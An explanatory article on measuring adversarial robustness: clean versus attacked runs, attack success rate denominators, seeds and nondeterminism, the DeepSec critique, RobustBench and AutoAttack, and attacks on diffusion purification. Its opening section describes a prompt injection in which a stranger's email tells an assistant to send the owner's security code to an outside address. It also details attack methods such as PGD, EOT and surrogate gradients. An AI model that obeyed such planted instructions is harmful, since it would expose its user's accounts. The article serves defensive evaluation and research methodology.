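# Reporting adversarial robustness experiments: clean and attacked runs, random seeds and the cost of defences

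## What a robustness experiment measures

An adversarial robustness experiment tests how well an AI system, or a defence added to it, holds up against inputs made to break it. Early experiments targeted classifiers, which are programs that label an input, for example as spam or not spam, or as a stop sign or a speed limit sign. Later experiments also attack chatbots, usually to get an answer that the model should refuse to give, and agents, which are language models that read files and operate software for a user. Ordinary testing is a poor substitute because it can miss rare failures that an attacker would deliberately look for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries, which a million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching.

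The results of a robustness experiment usually fit into a few percentages, which can be correct but misleading. This is particularly likely when researchers pool runs with and without an attack, fail to control for randomness, or don't report the cost of the defence.

### An assistant with and without a filter

Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email and calendar, and she asks it how many appointments she has today. One of her emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send her Facebook security code to an outside address. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment built from pairs like this, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. The stranger's instruction is a prompt injection, which can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text, with no formal way to tell them apart. If the owner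 installs a filter that removes whatever looks like an instruction from incoming text, an experimenter has to run the assistant in four conditions to learn whether the filter is worth having.

| | Clean run (no planted instruction) | Attacked run (planted instruction in the inbox) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Benign utility: the fraction of user tasks completed | Attack success rate (ASR): the fraction of attack goals met. Utility under attack: the fraction of user tasks completed all the same |
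| Defended | Benign utility, false positives, added time and money | ASR, utility under attack, added time and money |

Comparing the two undefended cells shows what the attack does to a system without the defence. An attack sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the defence, so Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the defence and attacking what remains. If the stranger's message never works on the undefended assistant, its failure against the filter is no evidence that the filter works.

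The difference between the two attacked cells measures how much the filter protects. The difference between the two clean cells measures how much the filter hurts performance when nobody attacks, which may be nearly all the time. Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be too much where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm. Comparing the clean and attacked runs with the filter on measures the damage that attacks still do. This can include cases where the attacker never obtains the code but stops the assistant from counting the appointments.

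*CT0* (2026), a preprint about a model for cybersecurity work, has real counts for this design. The experiment used 32 tasks from AgentDojo, each run once clean and once with each of two injection attacks, under no guard and under several different ones. Two of the guards, S1 and S2, came out like this:

| | Clean runs: user tasks completed | Attacked runs: attack goals met |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 23 of 32 | 16 of 64 |
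| S1 guard | 13 of 32 | 4 of 64 |
| S2 guard | 22 of 32 | 2 of 64 |

S1 cuts successful attacks to a quarter, which looks good on the attacked runs alone, but it also stops the assistant from doing ten of the 23 ordinary tasks it could do before. S2 stops it from doing one. The two guards differ by only two episodes out of 64 on the attacked runs, so the main difference between them is in the clean column.

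A single success rate over all 96 runs of each arm would obscure this, because it would depend on the attack share (the fraction of runs under attack) as well as on the guard. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) defines an accuracy for any scene, attacked or not, but it also uses a separate symbol for the probability of an attack.

A defence can make an agent fail harmless tasks, and it can also block or flag harmless inputs. The fraction of harmless inputs it blocks or flags is its false positive rate, which can be low even when benign utility is also low. *SafeClawBench* (2026), a security benchmark for agents, covers 42 harmless tasks on seven model endpoints, or 294 runs per defence. With no defence in place, the agents wrongly refused in 0.3% of runs (one run) but completed only 46.6% of the tasks. Nearly all the failures were something other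 than refusals, so a low refusal count doesn't show that an agent is still useful. Because agents can wrongly refuse even without a defence, researchers need the undefended baseline to measure how many refusals a defence adds.

Another measure is defence overhead, the extra time, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), computation or money that a defence requires. A filter that sends each email to a second language model adds delay and expense even if it never makes a mistake. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give a hypothetical medical parallel in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Whether the new treatment is superior still depends on its side effects and, in a broader sense of the word, its cost.

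### The attacker and the judge

An ASR is meaningful only if the experimenter specifies a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers. For the email assistant, the threat model might be that the attacker wants the security code, can send messages to the inbox but cannot edit the assistant's own instructions, and knows how the filter works. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model.

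The assumption that the attacker knows the filter comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, an old security rule that a design should stay safe when everything about it is public except a replaceable secret such as a key. This assumption leads to adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues regard a test without them as of very limited use, since existing attacks were developed against existing defences and may fail against a new one by accident. Debenedetti and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed sets of attacks, and it also applies to the counts above. The two injection attacks in *CT0* were fixed, so 2 of 64 measures how well S2 resists those two attacks. Someone who had studied S2 might do better, and the table doesn't show how much better.

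A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, must also decide whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it is supposed to apply. They illustrate the gap with a deliberately absurd rule that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". The rule is precise and would give an exact ASR, but the result would have nothing to do with safety. Real judges make errors that are harder to notice. Agent experiments carry an extra risk, because an injection good enough to hijack the assistant might also hijack a judging model that reads the same text. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore use fixed checks on the state of the simulated accounts before and after the run, such as whether the email with the code was sent.

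Even with a reliable judge, success can mean two things. The ASR that Debenedetti and colleagues call targeted counts the cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction. Their untargeted ASR counts every attacked case in which the agent fails to complete the user's task without harmful side effects. The gap between them can be enormous. *CT0* also includes a guard built on a fixed text-matching rule, and it stopped all 64 attacks, for a targeted ASR of zero. But the assistant finished the user's task in only 18 of those 64 runs, against 42 with no guard. By the untargeted count the attacker won 46 times out of 64. An attacker who only wanted to be a nuisance would be delighted with this defence. (The drop from 42 to 18 doesn't settle whether the rule also gets in the way of ordinary work. Only the clean runs can settle that.)

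Rules for counting several attempts at the same goal change the figure again.

### What to divide by

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly when there is no attack. Its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then tries several attacks on each image, each altering it slightly, and the classifier still labels 45 images correctly under the strongest attack tried on each. The fraction of inputs that remain correct under this test is the robust accuracy, here 45%.

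Papers use different denominators to calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Here the classifier labelled 90 of the 100 images correctly before the attack, and the attacks turned 45 of those right answers into wrong ones, which gives an ASR of 50%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides this way, by the images that the classifier first got right. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through audio, explains that the model's ordinary errors would otherwise inflate the score. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all images and treats ASR as 100% minus robust accuracy. That would give 55% here, because the 10 images mislabelled before the attack also count. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ even on whether an image must start out correctly labelled to count as an adversarial example.

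If *a* is clean accuracy and *r* is robust accuracy, and no wrong answer turns right under attack, the two versions are

ASR over initially correct images = 1 − *r*/*a* = 1 − 0.45/0.90 = 50%

error rate under attack = 1 − *r* = 1 − 0.45 = 55%

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier gets 60 of the images right when clean and 36 under attack. Its ASR over initially correct images is 1 − 36/60, or 40%, which looks better than the first classifier's 50%. Yet it labels only 36 images correctly under attack, while the first labels 45. A developer could lower this ASR by making the model misclassify more clean images, as long as the attack would have succeeded on those images anyway. Both denominators are valid. Dividing by the initially correct images isolates the effect of the attack, and dividing by all images shows what a user would experience under attack.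 Readers can usually work out both rates from clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but they can't work out either from an ASR alone.

The term "adversarial accuracy" also has more than one definition. The documentation of HEART Library, a software package for testing models against attacks, calculates it over only the images that the model classified correctly when clean, so the first classifier would score 45 out of 90, or 50%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates it over all the images, so the same classifier would score 45%.

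The formula's assumption also fails slightly in practice, because an attack occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one. If that happened to three of the ten images that the classifier had mislabelled, 48 would be right under attack. Calculating from the accuracy figures alone would then give 42/90, about 47%, when the attacks had spoiled 50% of the right answers. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that an estimate of this sort was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average across 36 models and 19 attacks.

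The convention for agents is different again. Debenedetti and colleagues divide by the total number of pairs of user task and attack goal, including pairs where the agent could not have done the user's task even without an attack.

### Running it again

These experiments involve randomness at several points. A classifier's weights start as random numbers, and its training images are shown in random order. A language model produces a probability for each possible next token and draws one. The temperature setting controls how random that draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token. Computers generate random numbers by formula, so an experimenter who records the seed, the number that starts the formula, can in principle repeat the same draws.

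In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) gave the same starting state to versions of the same random number generator in four common software libraries and did not always get the same stream of numbers. They used the full internal state, which holds far more than a seed does. One popular generator needs 624 integers and an index to describe its state. So the name and version of the software belong in the report alongside the seed.

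Results from hosted language models are even harder to reproduce. Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that some randomness remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remainder mostly to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles requests in batches, and the order of the additions depends on the batch size, which varies with how many other customers are using the server at that moment. *GYROval* (2026) cites the lab's demonstration, in which 1,000 runs at temperature 0 gave 80 different completions. With software that computes the same way whatever the batch size, all 1,000 matched, but the server's throughput fell by roughly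 a third.

Outside researchers rarely control the server. Microsoft warns that a fixed seed makes the outputs of its hosted models more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical ones. Sometimes users can't change the settings at all. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user posted an error message showing that GPT-5-nano accepted only the default temperature of 1.

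Setting the temperature to 0 changes what an experiment measures. Suppose a model can answer harmful requests only with yes or no, and at temperature 1 it says yes to each with 40% probability. An attacker then gets a yes in 40% of runs at temperature 1 but never at temperature 0, where the model always picks the more likely answer. Both figures are correct, but they describe different systems.

Even when exact repetition works perfectly, it provides almost no evidence about whether the finding holds, though it confirms that the original team ran what it claims to have run and is very useful for finding bugs. If each of 64 attacks has an independent 25% chance of success, the expected count is 16, but an experimenter who makes fresh draws will usually get between about 9 and 23. Someone who reuses the saved seed gets the original count every time and could easily mistake that for stability.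 A replicate avoids this problem by repeating the same experiment with fresh random draws.

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, trained ten kinds of image classifier with ten seeds each, on several sets of images, to see which kind performed best. On handwritten digits, the ranking changed greatly from one set of seeds to the next. It was more stable on a harder set of photographs, but one training run per classifier would not have been enough to establish that. They distinguish three kinds of reproducibility: getting the same results by rerunning the original code, getting statistically similar values by rebuilding the method, and reaching the same conclusion from a different experimental setup. A saved seed helps only with the first. The email filter's owner presumably cares most about the third, since the experiment didn't use her inbox.

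The Association for Computing Machinery, which awards badges to papers whose results other teams have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). "Reproduced" now means that another team got the result using the original team's materials, and "replicated" means that another team got it using its own. These meanings are reversed on a paper badged in 2019.

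## DeepSec and RobustBench: averaging over attacks, and a standard test

In *DEEPSEC*, an early attempt to compare many defences at once, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) released a platform that combined a range of published image attacks and defences in one codebase. Their score was more forgiving than robust accuracy, which counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack tried. They trained ordinary classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), attacked them and saved the altered images. They then measured how many of those images each defended classifier labelled correctly.

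Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher and the first author of the 2019 guidance on evaluating robustness, thought DeepSec's results were badly wrong. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected, among other things, that DeepSec scored each defence by its average over attacks and gave no measure of variance. He also brought the critique as a poster to the conference where DeepSec appeared and posted his objections on the project's GitHub page, where the DeepSec team answered several of them.

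### An average needs a population of attacks

On CIFAR-10, DeepSec highlighted a defence called NAT because it had the highest average accuracy across attacks. Carlini pointed out that stronger attacks had already reduced NAT's accuracy below that of a defence by Madry and colleagues. The Madry defence is a form of adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the classifier to label them correctly.

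In the GitHub thread *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the owner of the DeepSec repository agreed that security is a worst-case guarantee but defended a "statistical" version of it. He argued that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither is safe against every attack. Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy also comes in degrees, so nobody has to choose between perfect security and averages. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier of Madry and colleagues kept roughly 45% accuracy, while another defence, PixelDefend, kept 9%.

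The Windows comparison has some merit, because an average can describe the risk to ordinary users if its weights match how often they meet each attack. But DeepSec's weights came from the list of attacks that the team had implemented. Each attack limits either the largest change to any pixel (ℓ∞), the number of pixels changed (ℓ0) or the overall distance between the old and new images (ℓ2). DeepSec's average therefore describes an attacker who chooses among these attacks at random, which no real attacker would do. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% robustness would mean that the attacker first picks one of the limits, with probabilities of 50% for ℓ∞, 5% for ℓ0 and 45% for ℓ2, then picks a random attack of that kind, and fails 60% of the time.

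It's also easy to inflate such an average by including weak attacks. If one attack reduces accuracy to 0% and nine weak ones leave it at 90%, the average is 81%, even though an attacker who picks the strong one can make the model misclassify every test input.

Reporting only the strongest attack is better but can still miss something. Suppose a classifier labels four images correctly without an attack, and an experimenter tries two attacks on each image, both under the same limit.

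| | Label after attack A | Label after attack B | Worst case for the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Image 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Image 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Image 4 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The average over attacks is 50%, and so is the accuracy under the stronger attack, since the two tie. But an attacker who can try both will succeed on all four images. Write *c*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if the classifier labels image *x* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it doesn't. The three possible scores are then

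average over attacks = mean over *a* of [mean over *x* of *c*(*x*, *a*)] = 50%

strongest single attack = minimum over *a* of [mean over *x* of *c*(*x*, *a*)] = 50%

per-image worst case = mean over *x* of [minimum over *a* of *c*(*x*, *a*)] = 0%

The per-image score is never higher than the score for the strongest single attack, which is never higher than the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image score, but they note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. The four-image table is an extreme case. The per-image score also avoids conclusions such as "defence A does better against attack X and defence B does better against attack Y", which don't help the reader choose between the two defences.

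### Saved attacks, missing images and a faulty program

DeepSec made its altered images by attacking the undefended classifier, then tested every defended classifier on those same images. In the thread *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared this to testing existing malware on a new computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. All of it would fail because nobody had yet written malware for that computer.

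The repository's owner replied that the paper states near its start that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. He added that an adaptive attack depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove any particular one is the best. Two teams attacking the same defence can indeed get different answers, but that doesn't make the saved images a good substitute. They measure whether attacks transfer from one classifier to another, as Carlini acknowledged, and he asked the team to state that limit in the abstract and beside every general conclusion. Carlini said a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that defences work against attackers with full access to the model.

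DeepSec also tested defended classifiers only on images that had fooled the undefended one. This made two attacks, LLC and ILLC, impossible to compare. Both try to make the classifier choose the label that it considers least likely. LLC does it in one step and ILLC in many, and ILLC is much stronger. Against a classifier with adversarial training, the figures were:

| | Images that fooled the undefended classifier | Share of those that also fooled the defended one | Number of images (calculated) |
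|---|---|---|---|
| LLC | 134 of 1,000 | 38.8% | about 52 |
| ILLC | 1,000 of 1,000 | 16.3% | 163 |

A reader who looks only at the percentages would think LLC was more than twice as effective. In the thread *Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (2019), DeepSec's side replied that these numbers measure how well defences handle images that had already fooled a classifier, and that a separate table compares the attacks. Carlini accepted this reading but expected people to misread the numbers anyway. The counts don't fully settle the comparison either, because DeepSec didn't report how the defended classifier would have handled the other 866 LLC images.

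DeepSec also reported no error bars. It gave an attack success rate of 30.4% for its version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a simple attack that alters an image in one step. Carlini ran that version 16 times and got an average of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much spread, two single runs of the same attack would differ by more than 19 points about one time in twenty, so many of the gaps between attacks in DeepSec's table could have been noise.

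The larger problem was that DeepSec's version of FGSM was faulty. Repeating the run wouldn't have exposed this, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Carlini's version succeeded 66% of the time on the same model, nearly five standard deviations above the average for DeepSec's. Three other attacks also scored well below their published results. One of them, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and pulls the image back within the limit whenever it goes too far. DeepSec reported an 82.4% success rate for PGD, where earlier work had found 100%.

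DeepSec's version of adversarial training with PGD had faults too. It used a smaller model than the method requires, mixed in clean images, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DeepSec ranked this defence below a weaker form of adversarial training, contradicting earlier results.

A simple check of DeepSec's published numbers would have raised suspicion, because its attack on MNIST succeeded less often when it could change each pixel by up to 0.6 than when it was limited to 0.2. An attacker with the larger limit can make every change allowed under the smaller one, so it should succeed at least as often. A change of 0.5 is enough to turn any image solid grey, and no classifier can do better than guess on a solid grey image.

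According to the project's README, the team later reorganised the code for readability, but the README lists no corrections to the results. The software index ecosyste.ms shows that the repository was last changed on 21 May 2019 and had 15 open issues when the index updated its entry in 2024. Another paper, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, repeats several of the objections when explaining how its own platform differs.

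### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues updated their general guidance eight days before the GitHub comments on DeepSec. The guidance contains a checklist drawn from failed evaluations, and each item would have exposed the flaw in at least one of them. Several items concern what to report.

Clean accuracy comes early in the list, for the reasons given in the previous section. A defence that can refuse to label suspicious images needs more than one number, because its results depend on how suspicious an image must be before it is rejected. Suppose a strict setting rejects 95% of attacked images and 20% of clean ones, while a lenient setting rejects 60% and 1%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every setting. With the whole curve, a reader can pick a tolerable false positive rate (the share of clean images rejected) and see what share of attacked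 images the defence rejects at that rate. With a single point, the reader can't tell whether the researchers chose the setting that makes their defence look best. Carlini and colleagues add that in some applications the defence may reject attacked images but must still label noisy ones, so rejections of noisy images matter too.

Researchers should also report per-example success and the hyperparameters of each attack, which are the settings the experimenter chooses, such as the number of steps, the step size and the number of random starting points. These settings can change success rates by an order of magnitude. The number of steps matters particularly because an attack that stops too early makes any defence look good. On standard photograph collections, attacks with full access to the model generally need fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps to reach their best result. Attacks that can only send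 images to the model and see its answers may need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. If a report gives "PGD" without the number of steps, readers can't judge whether the attack ran long enough.

They also recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the size of the permitted change. The rate should never fall as the limit rises, and it should eventually reach 100%, because an attacker with no limit could replace the picture with another one. DeepSec's MNIST results would have failed this check.

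Finally, they ask researchers to release their code, a list of the software it depends on, and the exact trained model that produced the published results. A retrained model may behave differently, so attacking it wouldn't reliably test the original claim. Releasing the code also saves a lot of work. When some of the same researchers examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

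They warn readers not to follow the list mechanically and describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, didn't satisfy them all. Running three nearly identical versions of PGD would satisfy "tried several attacks" but reveal little more than running one. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defence, to a huge table of standard ones.

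### How AutoAttack scores a model

The checklist leaves much to the tester's judgement, so scores from two careful teams may still not be comparable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) instead put every model through the same test. They built a public leaderboard of image classifiers, ran the evaluations themselves rather than relying on developers' figures, and released many of the models for others to attack. In the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 (about 0.031).

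The test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run one after another. They need no tuning for each model:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to increase cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error during training.
2. The same method with a different measure of error, based on the gaps between the classifier's scores for the various labels. A developer can't weaken this one by multiplying all the scores by a constant.
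3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong label.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps track of the classifier's output, without using its internal workings.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to spoil. In the four-image example, attack A would spoil images 1 and 2, and attack B would then run only on images 3 and 4 and spoil both, so the final accuracy would be 0%. This procedure produces the per-image worst case and saves time by skipping images that have already fooled the classifier.

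The result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a fifth attack could find a weakness that the four missed, and checking every permitted change to an image would take too much computation. One defence on the leaderboard shows how large the gap can be. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Square Attack unexpectedly caused more than ten points of the drop, although it uses less information about the model than the other three attacks. Croce and colleagues suspected that the model was obscuring information those three attacks rely on, so they ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. The leaderboard has a separate column for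 the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

Clean accuracy stands beside robust accuracy on every row, to show what a defence costs in ordinary use. It would mislead on its own. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier got 94.78% of clean images right and 0% under attacks with an ℓ2 limit. The top three entries of the main CIFAR-10 ranking in 2021, which are history now, are a real case of the reversed ranking that an ASR can produce:

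| Place in 2021 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | ASR over initially correct images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 91.10% | 65.88% | 27.7% |
| 3 | 88.50% | 64.64% | 27.0% |

Ranking by ASR would put the three in exactly the reverse order. The differences are small, but no defender would prefer the third model on these figures. (It did have a disadvantage, which the leaderboard also records: the first two trained on extra data, while the third added only synthetic images.)

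### Defences that the leaderboard excludes

In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round their inputs to a few fixed levels. Three of AutoAttack's four methods use gradients, which measure how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output. If the gradients are zero, these methods have no direction to follow, even if many small changes would fool the classifier.

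They also exclude classifiers that run an optimisation procedure on each image before labelling it, since calculating gradients through it is very difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation. Finally, they exclude classifiers with random steps, such as diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it again. These classifiers can label the same image differently on each run, so robust accuracy has to be defined differently for them.

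Croce and colleagues admit that these rules could bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded defences. They preferred a reliable score for some defences to an unreliable score for all of them, and they promised to relax the rules if dependable standard tests became available. This seems reasonable, provided that readers don't take a defence's absence from the leaderboard as evidence against it. Croce and colleagues also state that a good score doesn't establish safety in deployment. The limits on pixel changes cover only some of what a real attacker might do.

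### Seeds, running times and library versions

AutoAttack's score could depend on the seed, because AutoAttack uses random starting points and Square Attack, one of its components, makes random changes. Croce and colleagues repeated the evaluation with four seeds on four models. Each run used one Nvidia Tesla V100 graphics processor.

| Image collection and limit | Clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation over four seeds, in points | Running time |
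|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 89.48% | 62.82% | 0.016 | 11.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 91.79% | 78.80% | 0.000 | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 60.38% | 28.84% | 0.018 | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 52.92% | 25.31% | 0.010 | 1.6 hours |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger collection. The spread is tiny compared with the 6.8 points that Carlini found for DeepSec's FGSM. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, 0.016 points is less than two images. So for a classifier with no randomness of its own, one AutoAttack run probably gives about the same result as other seeds would. This doesn't apply to language models, because sampling their answers adds another source of variation.

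The variation between seeds reflects only the randomness of the attack, because all four runs used the same trained model and the same images. If the 10,000 test images are a random sample of the photographs that the classifier might meet, the sampling error on a robust accuracy of 62.82% is about 0.48 points, roughly 30 times the deviation between seeds. Retraining the classifier could also change the score, and the four-seed check does not estimate by how much. Reporting "62.82% ± 0.016" without explaining that 0.016 is the deviation between attack seeds would give a false impression of certainty about the defence.

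The running times measure how long it takes to test a model, not the delay that a defence adds for its users. They depend on the size of the model, the hardware and the image collection. A short time can also mean that the model is weak, because AutoAttack stops working on an image as soon as one attack succeeds.

When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet, they found that the software version mattered more than the seed. The same model's clean accuracy differed by up to 0.16 points depending on the versions of PyTorch, which runs the model, and torchvision, which prepares the images. That is eight of the 5,000 test images, and 16 times the seed deviation for the ImageNet model. They suspected the cause was small differences in how the versions resize images. They fixed the requirements at PyTorch 1.7.1 and torchvision 0.8.2, and published the identifiers of the 5,000 images so that others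 could use the same test set. They didn't expect the version to change the ranking of defences.

The MALT paper, which introduced a later attack on image classifiers, also reports that clean accuracy changed with library versions. Robust accuracy changed with it, because images mislabelled before any attack count against both. A small drop in robust accuracy after a software update could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a slightly stronger attack. Rerunning the clean images in the new environment would expose the mistake, and takes far less time than rerunning the attacks.

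RobustBench keeps the attack constant to compare models. To compare attacks, a researcher has to keep the model constant instead, and one model isn't enough, because the best two attacks on a popular model from Madry and colleagues differed by only 0.03 points. *AttackBench* (2025) compared 102 attack implementations under a common query budget, which limits how many times each attack may query the model. Without such a limit, an attack can look stronger simply because it had more tries, as Square Attack did when it went from one starting point to 30. Comparing implementations rather than attack methods also makes sense, because two programs in DeepSec, both called FGSM, had success rates of about 33% and 66% on the same model.

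## Diffusion purification: testing a defence that is itself random

DiffPure, one of the random defences that RobustBench leaves out, cleans up an image with a diffusion model before passing it to a classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ahead of the best comparable adversarial training. Later papers reported lower figures, mostly because they changed the test rather than the defence. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reported 46.84%, and *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reported 17.19% with a standard attack and a stricter way of counting.

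### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is an image generator. In training it learns to remove random noise from pictures, so that later it can start from pure noise and end up with a new picture. DiffPure puts it to a more modest use:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image. If *x* is the image and *ε* is a fresh set of random numbers, the noisy version is √*α* · *x* + √(1 − *α*) · *ε*, where *α* sets how much of the original survives.
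2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model, in 100 small steps for CIFAR-10. Each step also adds a little new noise, so the result varies further.
3. Give the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier.

The attacker's changes are small, so the noise DiffPure adds should mask them while leaving the main shapes intact. There must be enough noise to mask the attack, but not so much that it erases what the picture shows. As Nie and colleagues added more noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. DiffPure's main advantage is that it works with an existing classifier and doesn't need training against any particular attack.

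DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy, and 70.64% robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size, without extra data, had 65.24% robust accuracy. But DiffPure took 10.56 seconds per image on an Nvidia V100, against 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unsuitable for real-time use. Because it also made attacking DiffPure very slow, they measured robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 of the 10,000 test images.

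With 512 images, the sampling error on 70.64% is about 2 points. The "± 0.39" printed beside the result doesn't include this error, because every run used the same images. Nie and colleagues also tested eleven adversarially trained classifiers on the sample and compared the results with their RobustBench scores. Ten of the eleven scored higher on the sample, by up to 3 points, so these 512 images were probably a little easier than average. Comparisons within the paper are still fair, since the competing classifiers were tested on the same images, but 70.64% isn't directly comparable with scores from the full test set.

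### Averaging over the noise

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, but a random defence gives a different gradient for every draw of noise, and a change that works under one draw may do nothing under the next. The usual solution is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker runs the image through the defence *N* times with fresh noise, calculates the gradient each time and follows the average:

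average gradient = (1/*N*) × [∇*L*(*x*, *r*₁) + ∇*L*(*x*, *r*₂) + … + ∇*L*(*x*, *r*ₙ)]

Here *L*(*x*, *r*) is the classifier's error after the defence has cleaned image *x* using noise *r*, and *N* is the number of draws. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of *N*, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which determines whether it makes that pixel lighter or darker. Suppose the true average gradient at one pixel is 0.1, and single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the scatter is bell-shaped, an attack with one draw per step moves the pixel in the useful direction 54% of the time. This rises to 67% with 20 draws and 87% with 128. Taking more steps can partly make up for having few draws. An attack with too few of both will fail on many images, making the defence look stronger than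 it is.

Nie and colleagues checked this by increasing the number of draws until robust accuracy stopped falling, which happened at five for this pixel limit. They then used 20. However, averaging only removes errors that differ from one draw to the next. If the method of calculating each gradient has a consistent error, robust accuracy will level off at the wrong value, and adding draws won't reveal the problem. Later results suggest that their gradients had such an error.

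### Weak gradients

An exact gradient has to pass back through all 100 denoising steps. Storing the intermediate results takes an impractical amount of memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. The method is exact in theory, but the equation solver introduces errors.

Lee and Kim used a shortcut that they call a surrogate process. It removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, for example ten instead of 100, so that the calculation fits in memory. The attacker uses the shortcut only to design the altered image, which is then tested against the full defence. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% (standard deviation 1.44 points) with surrogate gradients, so about 27.5 points of apparent robustness came from the choice of gradient method. For their analysis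 of purification settings, Lee and Kim used 200 PGD steps, 20 draws per gradient, 512 images and five runs.

AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 63.60%, nearly 17 points above the PGD result. A test that works well on ordinary classifiers can therefore overestimate this defence's robustness, which supports RobustBench's decision to exclude random defences.

Two attacks that need less computation were even less effective. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) can calculate the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy only to 81.45% in Lee and Kim's test. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this assumption is reasonable for a blur or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially. Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure on images made by attacking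 the undefended classifier, the design that Carlini criticised in DeepSec. DiffPure's accuracy on those images was 89.58%, about the same as on clean ones.

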